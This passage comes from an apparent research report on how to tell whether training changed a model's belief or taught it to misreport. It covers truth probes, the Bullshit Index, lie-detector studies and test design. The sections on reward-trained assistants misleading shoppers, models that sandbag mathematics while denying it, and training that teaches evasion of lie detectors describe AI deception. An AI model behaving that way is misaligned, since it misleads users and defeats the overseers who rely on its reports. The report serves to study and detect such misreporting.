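|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning mostly changed what the model said. Training on harmful advice changed all three measures a lot. After Open Character Training, the model behaved much like the one trained on harmful advice, but the probe's reading changed less.

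The rows aren't strictly comparable. The probe shift for character training is how much more the probe score rose for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those it would have rejected. It also comes from an earlier layer than the shift for harmful advice, and at that later layer it was 0.20. The 0.28 for harmful advice covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the two behavioural figures cover all 13 categories of statement in the experiment, including plain facts and claims about kindness.

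#### What the matched controls change

The persona models defended claims that were true both then and now 65% of the time. They defended falsehoods that the character would have rejected only 0.5% of the time. In the formula for the corrected defence rate, these figures and the 14% for the character's own false beliefs give

C = (14.2 − 0.5) / (64.9 − 0.5) ≈ 0.21

The persona models favoured the character's false beliefs over other falsehoods, but were much less committed to them than to truths. Models given Open Character Training also favoured the character's false beliefs, defending 62% of them and 13.5% of the falsehoods the character would have rejected.

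A model may also defend a claim less often because the character it is playing would back down. In a sample conversation from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary, a model playing Darwin asserts that light travels through the aether. When challenged, it stays in character and says that it is no physicist and that the question is beyond its competence. The prompt describes Darwin as a modest naturalist who acknowledges uncertainty, so a model imitating him well might back down whatever it believed. The 65% defence rate for true claims suggests that modesty isn't the whole explanation, but a tester can't assume that every retraction in character is a return to the model's own view.

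The controls for harmful advice are more puzzling. The trained Llama model defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% to 35%), as did the trained Qwen 3 8B (43% to 21%), while the original models defended truths more often. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the trained models aren't simply refusing to back down, because then they would defend truths just as firmly.

The trained models defended and reasoned from falsehoods at high rates in every category, including plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". Llama behaved as if it had come to believe these errors, but the probe detected almost no change, with a shift of only 0.01 on plain facts. Across categories, the link between probe shift and defence rate was weak enough to be chance, and probe shift had no link to downstream use.

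One explanation is that the model learned to favour the worse answer. Such a model would defend false claims and abandon true ones, as this one did. To do that, it would need to distinguish true from false, which is consistent with the probe hardly moving. The behavioural tests would then overstate how much the model believes. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute the high rates to the model sticking rigidly to whatever it appears to have said, which would also make the tests overstate belief. Neither explanation rules out a real change in how the model represents atrocities, where the probe did move.

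#### How closely do the measures move together?

The differences between kinds of training could come from the amount of training, so Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models on equal numbers of examples. For the persona, they used answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. With 7,049 examples each, Llama had a probe shift of 0.17 and a defence rate of 3% after the Lovelace training, compared with 0.44 and 46% after training on harmful advice, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

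The probe shift and the defence rate also disagree in the same control. With 4,000 examples, Qwen's probe shift was 0.03 for harmful advice and 0.07 for Lovelace, yet the model trained on harmful advice defended its claims 41% of the time and the Lovelace model 10%. With 7,049 examples of harmful advice, the probe shift rose to 0.29, but the defence rate fell to 33%.

Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether the probe and the challenge agreed about individual statements, by pairing 1,800 probe scores from 15 persona models with the challenge results. Statements with higher probe scores were more likely to survive the challenge, and the correlation within each persona averaged 0.21. The models defended about 7% of statements one standard deviation below the average score and 27% of those one standard deviation above it.

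Some statements may be more plausible, which could raise both their scores and their chance of surviving. To allow for this, the researchers used the change in each score during training instead of the score itself. The correlation fell only to 0.15, so plausibility doesn't explain all of the link.

These correlations are real but small. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in which statements the model defended, so the probe score of one sentence about cakes would barely help predict whether the model would defend it. The correlation also appeared only in persona models. Among models trained on harmful advice, the correlation within categories was −0.05, possibly because statements in the same category had shifted by similar amounts.

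Sturgeon and colleagues compare belief to layers of sediment. A model may say a sentence, then defend it, then reason from it, and finally represent it as true. Their results don't strictly follow this order. Models given Open Character Training defended what they said more often than models trained on harmful advice, but reasoned from it less. The models trained on harmful advice reasoned from plain errors that the probe still scored as false.

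### What happens under reward training

Neither paper trained models with graders' rewards. The closest evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied two Llama models trained by reinforcement learning to satisfy shoppers. It uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech produced with indifference to the truth.

In each test, a shopper who could see only the prices asked an assistant which of three products had a certain feature. The assistant had a private list of the products' features. Across tests, the cheapest product was listed as having the feature, listed as lacking it, or listed with no information about it. Before reward training, Llama 3 8B told the shopper that the cheapest product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it was listed as lacking it and 20.9% of cases where the list had no information. After training,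 the rates were 67.9% and 84.5%. Llama 2 7B changed by similar amounts.

To find out whether the models had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues asked them about the same features in multiple choice. They used the probability of the answer as a measure of belief, p, and recorded whether the model told the shopper that the claim was true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

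BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

r(p, y) = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs in the claims the model asserted and denied, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of claims asserted. An index near 0 means that what the model says depends closely on what it believes, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. A model that always says the opposite of what it believes has an r of −1, so its index is also near 0.

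After reward training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. In the terms used here, that is learned misreporting, at least when the list marked the feature as missing. When the list didn't mention the feature, the model had no knowledge to misreport.

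The index can also rise just because a model says "yes" more often. Suppose a model fully believes 50 of 100 claims and fully disbelieves the rest. If it asserts exactly the 50 it believes, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts 90 and denies only ten, all of which it disbelieves, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. This is a kind of indifference, but a much less thorough kind than a reader might infer from an index of 0.67.

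One of the paper's tables appears to contain a misprint. For GPT-4o mini without special prompting, it lists a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but the formula gives an index of 0.52 for that correlation. The other five pairs are wrong in the same way, as if someone had moved the decimal point in the correlations. The paper also reports that the correlations weren't statistically significant, which fits −0.048 better than −0.48. The misprint concerns a separate test of prompting and doesn't affect the results of reward training.

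The shopping experiment suggests that rewards can make a model say something different from what it would choose in multiple choice. But it has two weaknesses as a guide to the cake model. First, the truth was in the prompt, so a correct multiple-choice answer may only show that the model could still read the list. Second, the index cannot be calculated for a single claim that the model always asserts, because there are no denials to compare it with. A tester would need to apply the index to many baking claims, including some that the graders had taught the model to deny.

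### Recurring disagreements and their explanations

The same few conflicts between tests appear in these experiments and the earlier ones. The table lists explanations for them other than deliberate deception or simple experimental error. Learned misreporting is compatible with most of the rows, so no row is enough on its own to tell whether a model changed its belief or learned to misreport it.

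| What the tests found | Where it appeared | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the false answer but favours the truth in multiple choice | Models trained on graded wrongness by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues; shopping assistants studied by Liang and colleagues | Role-play in conversation; two answers chosen by context; partial revision |
| The model works from the claim but drops it when challenged | Models that had only read the claim in a prompt | Role-play; partial revision; a general readiness to agree |
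| The model applies the claim in one task and rejects it in another | The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity | Two answers chosen by context; partial revision |
| The model defends and uses a falsehood, but the probe hardly moves | Harmful-advice models on plain facts, in the work of Sturgeon and colleagues | Role-play; a habit of standing by bad answers; a misreading probe |
| The probe separates truth from falsehood less well, but multiple choice still favours the truth | Models trained on graded wrongness | A misreading probe; partial revision; damaged knowledge |
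| The probe score rises for the trained claim but not for related ones | The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on false baking advice | Partial revision; a probe that tracks familiar wording |
| Scores fall for facts that training never touched | The same Llama 3 model | Damaged knowledge; a shift in the activations |

Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out from behaviour alone, as the forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* also argues. A probe could help if it doesn't also respond to the role the model is playing.

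When results are averaged across test formats, a model that has partly revised its belief can look the same as one that gives different answers in different contexts. Suppose the cake model says 450°F in half of all tests. If training has only weakened its belief in 350°F, its answers should vary when the same question is repeated, and it should waver when asked to explain itself. If it holds two answers and the context selects one, it should say 450°F almost every time in some formats and 350°F almost every time in others.

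Damaged knowledge should affect comparison facts as well as the trained claim. It also tends to produce a variety of wrong answers, such as 375°F or 400°F, and doesn't explain why the model would return to exactly 350°F. A probe's errors don't affect the model's behaviour, so if they are the only problem, the behavioural tests should agree with one another and only the probe should disagree.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. The models trained on graded wrongness may have learned to play a careless character, and the same training may also have rotated the truth direction. The multiple-choice result and the probe result would then need separate explanations.

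### Must the model believe one or the other?

So far, the tester has been trying to find out which temperature the model believes, but in some cases it may not quite believe either. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *In-Between Believing* (2001) that people are often in states where it isn't quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't.

In a common example, Ben learns that roadworks have closed the bridge on his way to work. He tells anyone who asks that he'll take the long way round, but in the morning he sets off for the bridge. Does he believe that it is closed? *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore, 2023) says the natural response to such cases is that the person believes it in some respects and not in others, though the paper criticises Schwitzgebel's account of why.

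On that account, believing something means being disposed to act, speak and react as a believer typically would. Ben has some of these dispositions and lacks others. If his dispositions are mixed enough, there is no further fact about what he really believes. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* applies this account to people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but act as though they weren't.

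The model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems and rejected it in a critique looks like a case of this kind, because it had some of a believer's dispositions and lacked others. There may be no definite answer to which law it really believed, just as there may be none to whether Ben really believes that the bridge is closed.

The gravity model may have been 50% confident in the cube law, rather than in the in-between state that Schwitzgebel describes. A model with that degree of confidence should hedge in both tasks, while a model in the in-between state could be confident in each and give opposite answers. Schwitzgebel thinks that accounts of belief as probability can't handle such cases. We can partly test for the difference in a language model by checking whether its answers vary within each task or only between them.

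The opposing view is that one test should decide. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that speech and action can't both define belief, because they sometimes conflict, and that action should take priority. On this view, Ben believes the bridge is open, whatever he says. By the same reasoning, a model that says 450°F but writes oven code for 350°F believes the right temperature is 350°F.

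Marley-Payne mainly argues against the claim that only the states behind speech and conscious judgement are sophisticated enough to be beliefs. One defence of this claim is that what people say responds to evidence, while their habits don't. Marley-Payne answers with the example of a baseball fielder who can't say where the ball will land but uses its flight to run to the right place. A teenager may also ignore career advice from family but accept the same advice from friends. Neither speech nor action responds perfectly to evidence. This removes one reason to favour speech, but it doesn't by itself show that we should favour action instead.

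Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, also puts weight on action. On this view, a person fully believes something only if they both endorse it and act on it, because what matters most about beliefs is how people live. A model that says 450°F but writes code that uses 350°F wouldn't fully believe 450°F. It also wouldn't automatically count as fully believing 350°F, because action alone doesn't decide what it believes.

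Judging belief by action is especially risky when we suspect misreporting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone in Moscow in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, and whose behaviour gives no sign of the belief. Similarly, if graders rewarded 450°F in recipes, plans and oven code alike, a model could misreport in all three, and we would conclude from its actions that it believed 450°F was right. Speech and action are also harder to separate in a language model than in Ben, because oven code and an answer to a question are both text that training can reward.

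Some philosophers instead hold that a belief is an internal representation that plays the right role in inference and decisions, a view the encyclopedia entry calls representationalism. The probe matters more on this view, but it can't settle the question alone, because it can find a representation of "cakes bake at 350°F" that the model never uses. This may have happened in the game about the secret value, where pushing activations along the probe's direction hardly changed the answers.

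The operational definition used here requires consistency, use and representation together, so it allows for in-between cases. A tester should still be slow to declare one, because a badly fitted probe or an unfamiliar question format can also produce mixed results that don't reflect the model's beliefs. Ben's case is convincing because we know that he understands the question and knows how to drive to work. Before putting the cake model in the same category, the tester needs to know that each test works on ordinary baking facts and that the split persists when the questions are repeated. If both hold, reporting where the model relies on each temperature is more useful than choosing one as its real belief.

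## How can the tests be checked and combined when the model's beliefs are unknown?

Trying each test on ordinary baking facts shows whether the test recognises beliefs that the model reports honestly. It doesn't show how often the test mistakes a misreport for a belief, which is the error that matters most for the cake model. To measure that error rate, a tester would need a set of models that all say 450°F and a record of which ones revised their belief and which ones are misreporting it, but the only way to make that record is to test what the models believe.

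Cooney and colleagues describe this as circular. Anyone who builds a lying model to evaluate lie detectors has to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself lie detection. The collection can therefore include only models whose beliefs can be detected in at least some setting. It excludes any model that misreports so thoroughly that no known method exposes it, so the measured error rates will probably be too low for the hardest cases.

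Their own experiment had this problem. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. The models mentioned the belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers, and the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning showed it. A judge model that read the reasoning then scored 0.82 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. Part of that success came from the selection, since the reasoning revealed every lie in the set.

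Detectors that didn't use the models' reasoning did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. An activation probe from earlier work fell from a median of 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the activations as a model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. It scored 0.85 when the researchers put the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt instead of training it in, so the training probably caused the fall. An error rate measured on prompted lies may therefore be a poor estimate of the error rate on the cake model.

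### Training in a known belief

Researchers can try to train a chosen belief into a model, but they still have to test whether the model holds it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) hoped fine-tuning would spare them from guessing at a model's beliefs, but concluded in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it doesn't. Standard fine-tuning on example answers shapes what a model does, not what it believes, so a model trained to lie may have learned only a habit. Synthetic document fine-tuning aims to change beliefs, but Slocum and colleagues found that it works only sometimes, and researchers can tell whether it worked only by running the same tests they would run on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes this harder to check, because it removes the behaviour that would have confirmed the belief.

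Smith and colleagues also use examples to separate reflexive falsehood from strategic falsehood. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. We could test whether the dog is acting out of habit or strategy by changing what its owner believes. If it keeps whining when the owner is openly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

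Learned misreporting requires no intent, so it can be a reflex or a strategy, but a test can have a different error rate on each. Rewarding short answers about oven temperature seems more likely to teach a reflex. If so, testing on a collection of scheming models would be a poor way to estimate how well a test works on the cake model.

Even a test that ignores intent has to establish what the model believes. A model trained to give a wrong answer after some trigger may know that the answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But Gemini almost always stepped out of the fictional roles in the MASK benchmark when told to stop role-playing. They conclude that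 the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was sincere, though it contradicted Gemini's answers elsewhere.

Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. If we know any two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We know roughly what a dog wants, for example, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, and its only actions in a plain conversation are more words. Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. They recommend studying models that act in complex environments and finding out how beliefs persist from one context to another.

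### Three working criteria

*Telling FIBS* takes a more practical approach. It counts a model as believing a statement if any one of these conditions holds:

- **Contextual evidence:** the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
- **Neutral elicitation:** the model makes the statement once the tester removes whatever in the conversation was pushing it to say the opposite.
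- **Training:** the model does well on training data that it could do well on only by taking the statement to be true.

Researchers used these criteria to label 163,016 transcripts, almost all without investigating any particular model. Probes trained on the transcripts then worked on models with hidden goals, where the text alone can't show whether a denial is false. In the best demonstration, the researchers trained a model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer. When asked about graphics processors, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and none of 159 to free users. It told both groups it had no such goal. At the same cut-off, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. The system prompts differed by one line, so the wording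 is unlikely to explain the result.

For the cake model, however, the criteria can't settle whether the belief changed or the model learned to misreport it. Pre-training taught it 350°F, so by the training criterion it believes 350°F. The criterion has no rule for when later training cancels an earlier belief, so the model would count as a misreporter even if its belief had changed. The criterion doesn't establish a belief in 450°F either, since a model can do well on the graded answers by misreporting. Neutral elicitation requires removing the pressure, which in this case is in the weights. Supplying contextual evidence, such as a page from a baking textbook, might change the belief being tested.

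Requiring only one condition is also lenient, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein apply their four standards together. A lenient test makes sense for labelling thousands of clear cases, but not for deciding a single disputed one.

One of the models that *Telling FIBS* borrowed from Cooney and colleagues deliberately does badly at mathematics in English and denies it. The probe did worst on this model, telling its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. The researchers suspect that the cause is the model more than the probe, because the model may not believe it has this goal when asked about it without context. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on this model, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers placed an example of the model's bad mathematics earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC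 rose to 0.93.

They may be right, but the evidence also fits a weak probe. The probe was trained on falsehoods that contradict the context, and a wrong answer earlier in the conversation is contextual evidence. The oracle read the same model's activations, so its poor result isn't fully independent. Cooney and colleagues had also found that their mathematics models mentioned underperforming in their reasoning on 94% of unfamiliar problems, a higher rate than the gender models had on their own unfamiliar questions. The model may hold the belief while doing mathematics but not while answering questions about itself. But if researchers can explain a failed test by doubting the label, they can no longer use the label to measure the test's error rate.

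### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

Researchers can avoid some of this by training one model to give both correct and incorrect answers, depending on the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions. The training answers were correct if the prompt mentioned Alice and contained a systematic error if it mentioned Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so the answers for Alice show what the model knows.

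Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on prompts about Alice and applied them to prompts about Bob. They reported how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

Gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers but scored against the truth. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted to the truth on prompts about Alice. In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best kind of probe reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Another method, which used no examples of Bob's answers, identified Bob's prompts with an AUROC of 0.95 by detecting unusual patterns of probe scores across the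 layers.

Later papers treat it as settled that these models have hidden knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) uses them as a benchmark and describes them as retaining the correct answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the probe results as background for its method, which trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

That is reasonable for the quirky models, but it doesn't carry over to the cake model, whose graders rewarded 450°F no matter who asked. The cake model has no equivalent of Alice to bring out the old answer, which may no longer be there. The amount of training may matter too. Most of the quirky models were trained lightly, by adjusting a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap in the hardest test, down from 76%.

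### Familiar lies and new ones

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, shows how misleading a test's results on familiar cases can be. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models give false answers without being specially trained to. They first asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked again under pressure, such as a threat of shutdown or a user with a mistaken opinion, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. This method is much the same as neutral elicitation in *Telling FIBS*.

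The labels were unreliable. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, it changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% for one kind of sycophancy. Some of the apparent lies were random variation. Mentioning a user's opinion sometimes changed the answer towards that opinion and sometimes away from it, but the original labels counted every change towards it as sycophancy.

With the revised labels, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training. On other kinds it stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting a model without this fine-tuning. Neither more training nor more varied data closed the gap. Transfer depended on surface similarity. Training on one kind of falsely denied ability helped the models recognise deliberately bad chess, but training on factual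 lies didn't help with role-play.

Researchers offer three explanations. A model may have no access to the cause of its own answer, so it can't report that cause however much training it gets. The other two come from Smith and colleagues: some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, and the pressure may have changed what the model believed. Both would be faults in the labels, which can make a good test look bad. Selecting only clear cases, as Cooney and colleagues did, can hide a poor test's weaknesses. A tester who reads a published error rate should find out whether faulty labels or case selection is more likely to have distorted it.

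The cake model is a new kind of case for almost all existing detectors. A detector could therefore have an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar lies and a much lower one on cake temperatures, and the tester couldn't tell this from the results on familiar lies.

### A design for one trained model

Since borrowed error rates are so unreliable, the tester should plan the experiment around comparisons with closely related models. The table lists the useful ones.

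| Model | How to make it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Save a copy just before fine-tuning | Shows what the model said and represented about cakes beforehand |
| Cake model | Train on graded answers that approve 450°F | The model under investigation |
| True twin | Train on the same questions with the same graders, who now approve 350°F | Shows the effects of being graded on cakes, apart from the falsehood |
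| Likely reviser | Train on documents describing a world in which a different, plausible baking falsehood is true | Shows how often each test finds a revised belief |
| Likely misreporter | Train on answers from a model instructed to assert that same falsehood | Shows how often a misreporting model passes each test |

Of these, the original model takes the least effort to keep and is the easiest to lose. Without it, the tester can't fit a frozen probe or check whether the model already preferred 350°F before the training.

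The twin is necessary because fine-tuning can blur truths and falsehoods in general, as in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, and a low score for 350°F in the cake model could be part of that. If the twin's scores are equally blurred, the cause is training on graded cake answers. If only the cake model's scores are blurred, the cause is probably the falsehood, and the tester should compare that model's score for 350°F with its scores for other true statements. Ideally, the tester would train both models several times from different random seeds, since one run could revise the belief and another leave it in place.

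Using the likely reviser and likely misreporter doesn't remove the circularity, because their labels are only educated guesses. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the answers of an instructed model probably still resemble models following a prompt. The likely reviser and likely misreporter are still useful for checking the tests. If a test gives the same result for both, the tester shouldn't rely on it for the cake model.

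Before training starts, the tester should set aside contexts that the graders will never score, such as questions in Korean, oven code and bakery budgets. If training has already happened, the tester can search the training data for contexts that the graders didn't score. Some tests should also stay out of training. A sensible minimum is one each for generality, robustness and internal representations, the three kinds of evidence in Anthropic's summary of the work by Slocum and colleagues. Before seeing any output from the cake model, the tester should write down the prompts, the probe's layer and cut-off, and the results that would count for each verdict. Otherwise it is too easy to keep trying layers until one gives the expected answer.

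The tester fits the probe on the original model, using some cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. The tester then reports scores from both the frozen probe and a refitted one, for the cake model and the twin. The tester does honesty training last, and only on copies, because it can change the answers it is supposed to reveal.

### When a test becomes a target

Passing a test is evidence of a revised belief if models with revised beliefs pass more often than misreporting models do. Suppose 70% of the first group and 30% of the second defend 450°F when challenged. A successful defence then multiplies the odds of belief revision over misreporting by about 2.3. If the developer rewards models for defending their answers, and 95% of each group then passes, a pass no longer changes the odds. A belief metric is therefore harder to trust after developers have rewarded models for scoring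 well on it, as Sutradhar and Roger did with theirs.

Developers can cause the same problem without using the test in training if they use it to choose which model to keep. Suppose they fine-tune ten misreporting models, run the defence test on each, and keep one that passes. If each has an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes, and so looks like it believes what it says, is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

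Training against a probe carries a similar risk. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that such training can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. In one example the researchers examined closely, the lie detector responded mostly to whether an answer was true, but also to spurious correlations, and they could write an answer by hand that exploited them. Training samples far more answers than a person could write and reinforces those that score well. If a developer has trained on a test, the tester should give its result almost no weight, or measure the pass rates again on reference models that had the same training.

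### Combining the results

Suppose the cake model passes all four tests: it answers consistently, uses 450°F in its work, defends that temperature, and a truth probe rates it as more likely to be true. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the model's belief changed. We start with the odds of belief revision against misreporting. For each test, we then multiply those odds by the pass rate of models with a revised belief divided by the pass rate of misreporting models. The rates below are invented, because nobody has measured them for models like this one.

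| Test passed | If the belief changed | If the model misreports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 |
| Use | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Defence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.33 |
| Probe | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 |

If both outcomes are equally likely at first and the tests are independent, the ratios multiply to give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 16/17 (94%), that the belief changed. The consistency test adds little because so many misreporting models also pass it.

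Independence here means that misreporting models that pass one test are no more likely than other misreporting models to pass another. That is doubtful for the three behavioural tests, because a misreporting model that has learned a broad policy of applying the graders' mistake will pass all three. Three passes then provide about as much evidence as one. Counting only the defence test and the probe gives odds of 2.33 × 2.67, or about 6.2 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. This rough correction favours a high probability, because the defence test has the highest ratio of the three. Using the consistency test instead gives 77%.

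The independence assumption matters more when the tests disagree. Suppose the model passes the behavioural tests but the probe still indicates 350°F. On the rates above, the probe gives this result in 20% of models with a revised belief and 70% of misreporting ones, a ratio of 0.29. If the behavioural tests are independent, belief revision is still the likelier outcome, at 63%. If they share one cause and only the defence test counts, the probability of belief revision falls to 40%, and misreporting becomes likelier.

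A fourth behavioural test may therefore be worth less than a mediocre test of another kind. Mallen and colleagues similarly note that a method can help even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, provided its errors are different. A probe meets this condition only if it doesn't follow the approved answer. If it does follow that answer, the broad policy that fools the behavioural tests may fool the probe too, and even the 86% is too high.

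The result also depends on the starting odds. A tester who initially gave belief revision a 20% chance would end at 80% if the tests were independent, and at 61% if only the defence test and the probe were counted. The calculation also leaves out all other possibilities, such as partial revision or answers that vary by context. If the model's answers do vary by context, the tester should add that as a third hypothesis with its own pass rates.

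Finally, estimating the pass rates precisely would take far more reference models than anyone is likely to train. If 3 of 10 likely misreporters pass the probe test, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even if every reference model were labeled correctly, that uncertainty alone would turn the 86% into a range of 74% to 96%.
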